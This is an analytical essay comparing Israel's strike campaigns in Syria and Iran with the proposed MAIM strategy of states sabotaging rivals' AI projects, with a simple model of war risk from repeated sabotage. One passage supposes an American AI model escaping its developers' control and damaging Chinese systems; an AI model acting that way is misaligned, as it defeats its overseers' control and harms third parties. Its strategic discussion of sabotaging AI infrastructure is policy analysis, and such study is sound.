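**Is there a stated line?** Israel's first stated line was against Hezbollah getting game-changing weapons, so Hezbollah could tell roughly what would draw a strike. Its later line, against an Iranian military presence in Syria, was much harder to interpret, since a presence can mean anything from an air base to a few advisers. By 2022, when Israeli strikes were closing civilian airports in Syria, a Syrian official could not easily have said which act had caused a given strike.

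MAIM's clearest red line is an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if this were happening in a rival state, other states would clearly be justified in disrupting it. They defend leaving other red lines ambiguous. As an example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. Delaney similarly notes that Russia doesn't know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, and that this uncertainty still restrains it.

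Both examples are more persuasive about ambiguous responses than about ambiguous acts. Everyone would know that the power had gone out or that a jet had crossed a border, and the only doubt would be about the response. But AI research becomes more automated gradually, and there may be no clear day on which humans stopped mattering to it. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to laws that rely on vague words such as "reasonable". Those laws work partly because a court can settle what the word means, and the United States and China have no such court for AI.

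A threat deters only if the target believes it will be left alone when it complies. Israel's enemies had little reason to believe this. The strikes in Syria did not ease off when Iran's presence there shrank, and Israel kept bombing Hezbollah after the group stopped firing across the border in late 2024. Israel could correctly answer that Hezbollah was still rearming. But because the strikes were meant to punish or prevent rearmament rather than attacks, Hezbollah gained little by holding its fire.

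Shapira attributes this to what he calls Israeli strategic culture. Israeli leaders tend to assume that an enemy who acquires an advanced weapon will be more inclined to use it, which blurs the difference between what the enemy can do and what it intends. If a government thinks this way, the enemy can end the strikes only by doing without the missiles, because no promise about how it will use them would be enough.

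MAIM rests on much the same assumption, since its supporters say that Russia would not be reassured by American promises to use superintelligence peacefully. But it offers the target a better deal than Hezbollah had, because a state that kept developing ordinary AI and avoided a recursion would, in theory, be safe from serious attack. Showing that it had held back would be difficult. As Abecassis points out, AI capabilities advance broadly, so a model trained to program better will probably also be better at AI research. A government could therefore avoid a recursion in good faith and still appear to its rival to be approaching one.

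The saboteur would also have to limit its own AI development. Israel never offered to give up its precision weapons if Hezbollah did, and didn't need to because it was much stronger. An AI power that sabotaged its rival while continuing to advance its own AI would be asking the rival to accept defeat. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China did this, but he also thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably agree to limit its own AI. This is why MAIM's threat is mutual, unlike the threat in Israel's campaign.

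Reassurance might come from the leading state instead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries even if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It concludes that this would be hard if the adversaries were already convinced of the worst, but that in more realistic conditions such commitments might keep them from starting a preventive conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja would probably doubt this, since they think a state with superintelligence would be free to break its word. If they are right, the leading state could reassure its adversaries only by not building superintelligence.

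**Does an attack mean that the policy failed?** If a nuclear power has to retaliate, deterrence has already failed. Israel's Air Force commander, by contrast, reported 408 missions as an achievement, and nobody in the IDF suggested that each one was a failure to deter Iran. Judged purely as deterrence, the campaign was working less well in 2021, when it needed 36 attacks, than in 2013, when it needed 6.

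Hendrycks and Khoja don't regard a maiming attack as a failure either. Several critics at RAND, an American research organisation, had argued that the threat would not deter a determined rival, because giving up a project would leave the rival about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful against such a rival. The attacks would show how seriously other states took the matter and would make the rival spend money on protection instead of research. If the rival kept going, the other states would have proof of its intentions.

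Delaney's estimate of MAIM's chances relies on the same idea. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 percent. In this estimate, MAIM can work through Chinese attacks that slow American progress. By the standard used for nuclear deterrence, most of those outcomes would count as failures.

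Mazarr is harsher in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, and that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of this by making first strikes part of the system. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to earlier critics that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation and shouldn't be judged by the standards of nuclear deterrence. This is a good answer to the complaint that MAIM is a poor copy of nuclear deterrence, but it also means that MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence much less than its name suggests.

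Deterrence by denial is a better description. Abecassis explains that a state can deter by punishment, which makes an act not worth doing even if it succeeds, or by denial, which convinces the other side that the act will fail. Sabotage could deter by denial if a government came to expect that others would wreck any project it started. An occasional attack would then strengthen the policy by confirming that expectation. But the attack has to be convincing enough that it seldom needs repeating. Israel's strikes and the sabotage in Iran were rarely that convincing, because the target could usually replace what it lost.

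Israel therefore combined a deterrent warning about certain weapons with attacks that continued regardless of what the enemy did. MAIM has more features of deterrence, at least in theory, but how much this matters depends on whether states could make repeated sabotage unnecessary.

### Can repeated force deter?

Israeli strategists have a theory, called cumulative deterrence, that repeated strikes are themselves a way of deterring. A single defeat may do little to change an enemy's mind, but a long series of defeats gradually convinces it that force will not work, and it eventually lowers its aims. The standard example is Egypt, which fought Israel repeatedly and made peace in 1979. If the theory is right, it was a mistake to treat each of Israel's strikes in Syria as a failure to deter, because each one contributed to deterring the enemy.

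Egypt is a doubtful model for this. It had learned that it could not destroy Israel, but it also got the Sinai Peninsula back in return for peace. Israel offered Iran and Hezbollah nothing similar, and it's hard to think what it could have offered.

Inbar and Shamir make the more modest claim that mowing the lawn deters temporarily at best. This fits Israel's experience better, but it is difficult to test because a quiet year can be taken as evidence that the last round worked and a violent one as a sign that the next is due. The only test is whether the quiet periods grew longer or the enemy became more cautious, as one would expect if deterrence were building up.

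Some evidence suggests that the campaign was building up deterrence, such as the Quds Force's greater caution on the Golan after May 2018. But as the strikes accumulated, Hezbollah became bolder from 2022, and Iran did in April 2024. Both had reasons besides the strikes, but any deterrence the campaign had built up was too weak to outweigh them.

The restraint and silence that helped Israel avoid a war may explain why, because they also made each strike easier to ignore. An enemy that can ignore an attack may learn nothing from it, except perhaps that the attacker is anxious to avoid a bigger fight. Israel's full-scale war against Hezbollah in the autumn of 2024 did deter the group from attacking across the border, but only for about 15 months.

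Repeated strikes were better at deterring a particular method, since they apparently persuaded Iran to stop shipping whole missiles to Hezbollah. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for a similar effect when they suggest tying the threat of sabotage specifically to an intelligence recursion, so that a determined rival would choose less dangerous ways of developing AI. Israel's record gives this some support, but the guidance parts that Iran sent instead were harder for Israel to find and no less dangerous. An AI developer under attack would also have reason to choose the methods its rivals would find hardest to detect.

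In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain why such methods could become available. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) Better algorithms and hardware reduce the need for enormous data centres, and sabotaging the largest projects wouldn't stop those improvements. They therefore expect deterrence to slow AI for a time but not halt it permanently. To keep a rival at the same level, a state would have to watch for smaller and smaller projects and sabotage more of them.

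### From a reserved threat to routine sabotage

In a standing sabotage regime, states would continually sabotage each other's AI projects instead of keeping the threat in reserve. No government would need to choose this as a policy. The IDF carried out strikes for two and a half years before it wrote them into its doctrine, and MAIM could turn into a standing sabotage regime in a similar way, through decisions that each seemed sensible at the time.

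Vague red lines would make continuous sabotage more likely. Abecassis worries about "salami slicing", in which a developer advances in steps too small to justify an attack individually. He sees this mainly as a way for the developer to escape punishment, but the other state can also answer each step with an act of sabotage that seems too small to justify a war. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no obvious threshold, and thinks this will reduce the temptation to attack. That might be true of missile strikes, but gradual progress could make minor sabotage more tempting, because a state that never sees the decisive moment for a large attack may settle for a small one every few months.

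Uncertainty about a rival's progress also encourages repeated sabotage. Even developers struggle to predict how capable their next model will be, and they can improve a model considerably after the main training is over. A foreign intelligence service knows less than they do. It would also have trouble judging what its sabotage had achieved, since a developer may be able to resume work from an earlier saved version of a model. A cautious government that could not tell whether its last attack had worked would be inclined to order another. Israel could judge its results more easily because it could photograph warehouses before and after attacks, but Shelah and Valensi still found success hard to measure once production had moved out of reach.

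Inspections would reduce this uncertainty, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs to know when its rival has crossed the line to make the threat, but it can't know that without the inspections the threat is supposed to produce. A state could avoid this problem by sabotaging first and negotiating afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this when they write that, if other communication fails, the rival would learn from early attacks that it had crossed a line.

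The third pressure is that covert sabotage is relatively cheap and easy to deny. Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal, while a missile strike on another country's civilian data centre would break with all recent practice. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's data centres, since that is their job even when the stakes are low. Once those units have the means to attack, they may keep finding new uses for them, as the IDF did once it had the intelligence and aircraft for regular strikes.

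Deniable sabotage also has a weakness as deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker, because the risk of sabotage can deter a government regardless of who is behind it. That is plausible as long as the developer realises it was attacked. If it blames a failed training run on its own engineers, it has lost time but received no warning. If it suspects sabotage but doesn't know who was responsible, it can't tell whose limits it exceeded or whom to negotiate with. Attacks that the developer never detects can only delay a project. A state that relied on them would be running a campaign against its rival's capabilities, even if it called the policy deterrence.

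Two tabletop exercises about advanced AI offer a little evidence of how people might behave under these pressures. Abecassis reports that teams playing the United States and China commonly used covert sabotage against each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but he had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development. He calls the sample limited, and players in a game risk nothing by attacking. Still, the games usually produced something close to continuous mutual sabotage rather than a threat that both sides held in reserve.

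Such a regime might not stay at that level. Barnett and Scher suspect that the available methods could run out. The two sides would then have to stop or find something stronger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks useless, leaving only the threat of missiles.

Some proposals aim to prevent the slide into continuous sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to preempt each other's AI progress, and to make their AI systems harder to destroy, which is nearly the opposite of what MAIM's supporters advise. He admits there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals or sabotages American AI. This would be deterrence in the ordinary sense, with a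 recognisable offence and a penalty that the government hopes never to impose. But a state that was secretly sabotaging its rival's projects would find it awkward to announce penalties for sabotaging its own.

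## Do the conditions Israel relied on hold between AI powers?

The conditions Israel relied on mostly do not hold between the United States and China. Each can find the other's data centres but can't easily tell how its research is going. Each could retaliate, and most of the targets are on the home soil of a nuclear power. Covert cyber operations suit these two countries better than air strikes, though the target would probably recover. The conditions hold better when a strong state acts against a much weaker one, but weak states seldom have AI projects advanced enough to be worth sabotaging.

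CNAS set out the conditions in April 2020, when the campaign was going well. It advised the United States to set limited aims, and to run such a campaign only where it had better intelligence than the enemy and enough military superiority to make effective retaliation unlikely. It also recommended keeping messages deniable and casualties low, pursuing diplomacy with other powers in the area, and stopping once the strikes no longer achieved anything. Israel had a third country, Syria, to strike in, which is a further condition that CNAS took for granted.

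CNAS was writing about Iran and its allies, so applying its list to AI is an extrapolation. CNAS doubted that the United States could copy Israel even against Iran, because the American government might be too big, too slow and too divided over strategy, and a superpower might find so much intelligence work worthwhile in only a few regions.

### Limited aims

In 2013 Israel wanted to keep a few kinds of missile from Hezbollah, which could lose all of those shipments and still have a large arsenal. A state that sabotages a rival's AI might also have a narrow aim, such as stopping an intelligence recursion. But MAIM's supporters think sabotage is worthwhile because they expect superintelligence to determine which country dominates the others. If they are right, a government whose project keeps failing may fear for its survival, and it would have more reason to fight back than Hezbollah had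 over a convoy.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the stakes are so high. They estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States, and they think it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. They also think nuclear weapons might still deter a country with superintelligence. If they are right, the target has less to lose from sabotage, but the attacker also has less reason to attack.

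### What each side can see

The largest AI facilities are easier to find than the trucks, warehouses and workshops that Israel targeted. Stargate UAE, an AI data centre project in Abu Dhabi with American, Emirati and Japanese partners, will use 200 megawatts in its first phase, enough for roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to TechSpot. The planned campus around it would cover ten square miles and eventually use 5 gigawatts. In April 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google" (The Next Web, 2026). The video switched from a blurred satellite view to sharp night-vision footage.

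Progress inside the buildings is much harder to follow, as Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Intelligence services can count chips and data centres, but AI also advances through better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data, which satellite photographs don't show. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models. Senior officials in Washington said it had surprised them.

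Arnold writes that American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. They might also miss a new model design that did put China ahead. He adds that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that a foreign intelligence service would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites.

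Arnold thinks China has the easier job of spying on its rival's AI projects for now. American companies guard their secrets poorly, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state that faces few limits on surveillance at home. But Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps foreign analysts. Delaney also doubts that American projects are secure enough to stop China from tracking their technical progress. If either country has the intelligence superiority that CNAS calls for, it is probably China, which also has more reason to use it while its AI is behind.

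The spying could itself cause problems. An intruder who can monitor a project can often steal its results too, and the victim can't tell which the intruder intended. Arnold also expects states to feed each other false information to make their own projects look less advanced. A government that succeeded would be safer from sabotage, but a rival that discovered the deception would trust reassuring evidence even less.

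Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that it would do so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of their proposal against an unregulated race, but it doesn't make the position of the United States or China any more like Israel's. When Israel failed to stop a convoy, Hezbollah got a few more missiles, and Israel could wait for the next convoy. A government that expected one missed project to mean permanent defeat would probably act on much weaker evidence, and so attack harmless projects more often.

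### Who could hit back

Israel could strike in Syria partly because its enemies expected to lose a war. Neither the United States nor China can rely on the other expecting to lose. Either could answer sabotage by attacking the other's AI companies or power grid, and both have nuclear weapons. Even Iran, a much weaker state, could reach civilian targets inside Israel. Amr Yossef writes in a 2021 Modern War Institute article that Iran launched a cyberattack on Israel's water infrastructure in April and May 2020, and that Israel retaliated with a cyberattack on the Iranian port at Bandar Abbas.

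Wildeford and Delaney argue that fear of retaliation could deter the saboteur. By their reading, the American nuclear posture review of 2018 declared that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney add that a leading state could encourage that decision by committing in advance to massive retaliation and by protecting and concealing its projects.

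Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, but this doesn't explain why the saboteur would risk a counterattack from its victim. They come closer to an answer when they argue that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Few governments accept this today, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change once officials grasp the stakes, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They may be right about the norms, but the victim would still have to agree that it had been bidding for dominance, and a government that saw itself as merely ahead in a commercial technology would regard the sabotage as unprovoked.

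Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it may look more serious than the attacker intended. He also notes that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. In that case, though, the sabotage would be part of a war rather than a campaign kept below the threshold of war.

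Yossef calls open strikes of the Israeli kind "unthinkable" against China or Russia, and recommends that the United States learn from Israel's clandestine and cyber operations instead. He also suggests using proxies, such as defence contractors, for operations that need not be attributed to the American government. But he intends these operations to counter attacks that China and Russia were already making on the United States, not to cripple a Chinese industry in peacetime.

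His distinction fits how great powers behave. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), American intelligence agencies assess that China and Russia, among others, are conducting or expanding campaigns short of war against American allies, and expect the trend to last until at least 2030. None of this has led to open war between the United States and either China or Russia. States might also tolerate minor sabotage of AI projects. They would probably tolerate much less if they came to believe, as MAIM's supporters do, that losing the race could end their independence.

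### Data centres in an immunity area

In Syria, Israel could hit Iranian and Hezbollah weapons without attacking Iran or Lebanon. The United States and China do much of their most important AI work at home, so most of the targets are in what Israelis would call an immunity area. Hezbollah's rockets protected its workshops in Beirut for years, and a nuclear arsenal is a far stronger deterrent. Saboteurs did operate inside Iran, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

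Some targets are in third countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf, and factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips. Neither place resembles Syria during its civil war. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is stable and has powerful friends and a large stake in its data centres. A company that feared attacks abroad could also build more at home, whereas Iran had to send missiles to Hezbollah through another country.

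Chips on their way to a rival are the closest equivalent of the convoys Israel struck. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the supply chain for the best AI hardware so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years. The United States already restricts exports of such chips to China, which it can do openly and without violence. Smugglers and suppliers adapt to these restrictions much as Hezbollah's adapted to Israel's strikes. In Ferguson (2026), *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, a technology investor attributes much of China's progress in AI to the failure of these controls and to the American and European companies that undermined them.

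### What Iran's drones damaged

The war with Iran provided the first good evidence of what happens when a state attacks large data centres. On 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli strikes began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon confirmed this and warned customers to expect a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The article *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* calls this possibly the first time anyone had targeted such facilities in a war. The attacks disrupted banking, payments, food delivery and business software.

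The damaged sites were still mostly offline in mid-September, and Amazon had given no date for finishing the repairs, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). By comparison, Iran lost about six weeks of enrichment to the 2021 blackout at Natanz. Open attacks on buildings can evidently keep a data centre offline for a long time.

Some customers also lost data permanently (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Amazon stores copies of data at several sites within a region so that the data survives if one site fails. This protection has limits when an attacker physically destroys several sites in the same region (CircleID, *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*).

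But these were ordinary cloud facilities, and there is no sign that losing them delayed anyone's most advanced models. Amazon told its customers to move their data to other regions. A company developing a leading AI model would presumably keep copies of it far apart, so an attack on one site would destroy chips and buildings but leave the model intact. The researchers would also still know how they made it.

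Like Iran's enriched uranium, a trained model stores the results of past work, but it is much easier to copy and hide. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a developer can also rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere. Losing hardware would matter most to a country short of chips. Delaney suggests that China's lack of computing power might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. The same damage could therefore delay a Chinese project longer than an American one.

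Delaney also writes that the military might not trust a model with sensitive work if the developer suspected that a rival had tampered with it, or if the rival merely claimed to have done so. This kind of harm has no equivalent in Syria, because a missile that reached Hezbollah was usable whatever Israel said about it. But suspicion would probably fade as the developer checked its systems, and people would stop believing a rival that made the claim too often.

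### How the target would adapt

Hezbollah and Iran responded to attacks by sending smaller parts, moving work into cities and digging into mountains. Wildeford and Delaney expect that AI developers could similarly spread training across several places, conceal their data centres, or build them underground.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that none of this is easy today. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily. Protecting these buildings and the laboratories' information and supply chains would take so much time and effort that a developer would fall behind its competitors.

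They are probably right about the next few years, but Wildeford and Delaney are probably right about the longer term. Iran also found it expensive to build inside mountains, and did it anyway. Early sabotage would strengthen the case for spending the money, since a government would learn that its projects were vulnerable but still be able to continue them. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to refrain from the most provocative forms of protection, but a state already under attack would have little reason to agree.

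Defences against cyberattack may improve faster than defences against bombs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest a leading project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws. They also observe that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. If that remains true, the covert operations Yossef recommends would be relatively safe for the attacker but do little lasting damage to a well-protected project.

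Secrecy would also make the intelligence problem worse. After the sabotage of 2020, Iran restricted inspections, and outsiders lost track of its centrifuges. AI companies under attack would likewise publish less and admit fewer visitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that begins hiding its work, leading a rival to conclude wrongly that a certain data centre is training the most advanced system so far. If covert methods had stopped working, the rival might consider firing missiles at the data centre.

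### Silence and casualties

Israel's silence worked because Assad was also willing to say little. AI companies have customers and investors, who notice when a service fails. After the first strike in the UAE, Amazon said only that "objects" had hit a data centre and caused sparks and fire. W.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* reports that Amazon was publicly blaming drones by the evening of 2 March. Iran also had little interest in hiding its attacks. In July it claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

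Covert sabotage would be easier to keep quiet than a drone strike, since the targeted company might prefer to call it a technical fault. A Chinese company with close ties to its government would find it easier to stay silent than an American one. If an American company revealed an attack, the US government would face public demands for a response. Israel kept silent about its strikes to spare Assad that pressure.

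A deniable message works only if the target knows who sent it and the public does not. Israel managed this because hardly anyone else had both the aircraft and the motive to bomb Hezbollah's missiles. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could make attacks harder to attribute by imitating another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter without attribution. Even if they are right, several countries would have reason to interfere with a leading AI project, so a state whose project was sabotaged might blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

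Keeping casualties low seems the easiest of CNAS's conditions to meet. Covert sabotage of a computer system need not kill anyone, and an attack on a remote data centre would probably kill few people. Indirect harm is harder to limit, because the same facilities may serve banks, hospitals and government offices. The American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, and did not say whether the Iranian strikes had affected it. An attacker trying to delay research could accidentally interrupt a military service as well. Killing researchers, as happened in Iran, would violate this condition.

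### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

Diplomacy with Russia let Israel keep flying over Syria. The United States and China are now starting to build their own channel. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). After President Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, the White House announced that the dialogue would continue by November. The two governments also agreed to a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI is the administration's new term for AI). China's State Council confirmed the agreement in nearly the same words but kept the term AI (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The countries also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*,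 2026).

The purpose of the channel is still vague. Scott Bessent, the U.S. Treasury secretary, wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its models is involved in a serious incident (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). EconoTimes found that, as of mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

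The channel between the American and Chinese governments also differs from Israel's hotline with Russia. Israel warned Russia so that it could attack a third party without hurting Russians. If China sabotaged an American project, the government receiving the warning would also be the victim. Neither side would warn the other about covert sabotage against it, so the channel could not make a campaign safer in the way that the hotline with Russia did.

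The channel could still prevent some mistakes. If an American model escaped its developers' control and damaged Chinese systems, a prompt warning might keep China from treating this as a deliberate attack. If a third country sabotaged projects in both, each government could tell the other that it was not responsible. These messages would help only if the other side believed them, and it would have less reason to if the two had been secretly sabotaging each other for years.

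### Knowing when to stop

CNAS advised states to end a campaign once strikes stopped producing results, but also to plan only one step at a time. A government that plans this way will find it difficult to stop at that point, because it has never decided what would count as enough. Israel had this problem, and struck most often in the years when its researchers found the benefits hardest to identify.

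An AI power would probably find it even harder than Israel to stop its sabotage. Israel could stop bombing Syria for a month and lose little, and it stopped for much longer after the Russians arrived. An AI power's leaders might fear that a pause of a few months would let the rival get ahead for good. If the rival was also sabotaging them, its leaders would have the same fear.

### Strong states and weak ones

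The conditions Israel relied on hold better when a great power sabotages the AI project of a much smaller state without nuclear weapons. The great power could watch the project more closely, would have less to fear from a war, and might find the target's neighbours willing to ignore the sabotage. A large data centre in such a country would be in much the same position as Iraq's Osiraq reactor, which Israel could bomb because Iraq was unable to respond in kind.

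But there would usually be less to gain. Ferguson argues that AI strongly favours major powers over smaller rivals, because the most capable systems depend on massive data centres. A small state is therefore unlikely to be the first to build superintelligence. He expects many second-tier powers to acquire dangerous AI-guided drones, but they would use chips and freely available models that are already widespread and easy to conceal, so sabotaging one large facility would not stop them. The main exception might be a small state that stole a leading model and had enough chips to run it at scale.

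Russia is weak in AI but has a large nuclear arsenal. Delaney suggests that it may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, since it has little hope of competing with them. Russia would also have less AI to lose if the United States retaliated in kind. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states in Russia's position might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their models. Israel never faced an enemy that had little to lose from mutual sabotage and a large nuclear arsenal to deter open war.

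Iran was able to threaten American AI projects without nuclear weapons. In April 2026 it said it would hit the Stargate campus if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). This was a deterrent threat in the strict sense, because Iran specified what would trigger the strike and the United States could protect the campus by not attacking the plants. Modern War Institute's *The Hidden Systems of Modern War* argues more broadly that a weaker enemy may not need to defeat American forces if it can make shipping, insurance and other commercial systems too costly to sustain.

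Hindustan Times reported that the drone strikes had made it harder for the Gulf states to present themselves as a safe place for AI, and that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus as of September, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait. Still, a great power that sabotages a weaker state's AI should expect retaliation against its own companies abroad, even if its home territory is out of reach.

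## How do delay and the risk of war add up when sabotage is repeated?

Each act of sabotage causes some delay and carries some risk of war. This trade-off can be fairly good while each operation does a lot of damage, but it gets worse as the target adapts, because the same delay then takes many more operations. If two rivals sabotage each other equally, both risk war without either gaining a lead.

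### A simple model

The model below uses invented numbers for illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities for an AI project. Suppose a project needs W months of work. A rival carries out r operations a month, and each destroys s months of work. In an average month the developers do one month's work and lose rs months of it, so they finish after W/(1 − rs) months. If rs is 1 or more, they lose work at least as fast as they do it and never finish.

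Say the project needs 24 months of work, and the rival strikes every four months and destroys two months of work each time. The project then takes 48 months, and the rival carries out 12 operations. Two months is plausible, given that Iran lost about six weeks of enrichment to the 2021 blackout at Natanz.

Now suppose the target adapts, as Hezbollah and Iran did, until each operation destroys only half a month of work. At the same rate of attack, the project takes about 27 months. To stretch it to 48 months again, the rival would have to strike every month, 48 times in all.

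If each operation also has a chance p of starting a war, the chance of at least one war over n operations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 2 percent, the results are:

| Work lost per operation | Operations per month | Months to finish | Operations | Total risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.25 | 48 | 12 | 22% |
| 0.5 months | 0.25 | 27 | 7 | 13% |
| 0.5 months | 1 | 48 | 48 | 62% |

The total delay always equals the number of operations multiplied by the damage each one does. Spacing operations out therefore doesn't reduce the number needed for a given delay, and it helps only if it makes each one less provocative. Israel spaced out its strikes for that reason.

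Stopping a project for good is much riskier than slowing it, because the sabotage has to continue indefinitely. A rival that destroyed two months of work every two months would carry out 60 operations in ten years, with a 70 percent chance of war over that period.

### Two hundred strikes without a war

Israel's record gives a rough idea of how large p might be. Published counts of its strikes vary widely, but 200 is a reasonable round number for the years before October 2023, and none of those strikes started a full-scale war. Surgeons face a similar problem when they estimate the risk of a complication that none of their patients has had. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a formula for this, often called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95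 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

For 200 strikes, that limit is 1.5 percent. If each strike had carried a 1.5 percent risk of war, Israel would have had about a 5 percent chance of carrying out all 200 without one. A higher risk would have made that chance smaller. The true risk could also have been close to zero.

Using 1.5 percent to calculate the risk of a longer campaign would be a mistake, because it is a pessimistic limit rather than a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism in such limits compounds when people combine them. At 1.5 percent each, 48 more strikes would carry a 52 percent risk of war. A Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior assumption about p and updates it on the record, gives a much lower figure. If every value of p seemed equally likely before the first strike, the risk over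 the next 48 is about 19 percent. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, it is about 10 percent.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that supposedly neutral assumptions can conflict like this, and recommends using whatever else is known about the risk. In Israel's case, the Syrian civil war was keeping its enemies busy, so the risk per strike was probably lower than it would be against a rival that was not already fighting a war.

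The choice of years also makes the campaign look less risky, because the quiet decade ended when war came. If we count the April 2024 strike on the Iranian consulate as starting a war, there was one war in roughly 200 strikes, which is consistent with a risk of up to about 2.4 percent per strike.

### Where the model goes wrong

Operations do not all carry the same risk. If 190 of 200 strikes each had a 0.1 percent chance of starting a war and the other ten each had a 10 percent chance, the total risk would be 71 percent. Leaving out those ten would cut it to 17 percent. A saboteur that can identify the most dangerous operations and skip them therefore runs much less risk than the formula implies. The consulate strike suggests that Israel could not identify them.

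The risks also aren't independent. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival will tolerate any amount of sabotage, and otherwise each operation has a 4 percent chance of starting a war. The first operation then carries an average risk of 2 percent, but the chance of war over 48 operations is 43 percent, compared with 62 percent if each operation carried an independent 2 percent risk. Each operation that doesn't start a war is evidence that the rival is tolerant.

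In practice, p changes over time. Israel and Hezbollah learned which attacks the other would absorb, and this probably lowered the risk for a while. But the target may also become stronger or angrier, and the attacker can miss this during years of quiet.

The model's biggest omission is the risk of war without sabotage. If a rival would otherwise start a war to stop the project, a 22 percent risk of war might be an improvement.

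### What formal models say about preventive war

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models two states that bargain while a new military technology spreads. Once one state has the technology, the other has some chance of acquiring it in each period. The state without it cannot credibly promise not to demand more once it has the technology, so the state that already has it may prefer to fight now. In the model, this happens only if the expected shift in power is larger than the two states' combined losses from war and is likely enough to come soon.

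Suppose, for illustration, that the leader would win a war 90 percent of the time while it alone had the technology, but only 50 percent once both sides had it. War would do each side damage worth a tenth of what they are fighting over, and both value each period 5 percent less than the one before. Under Bas and Coe's formula, the leader attacks if the other side's chance of getting the technology exceeds about 5 percent per period. That threshold rises to about 11 percent if the leader would still win 60 percent of the time once both had the technology.

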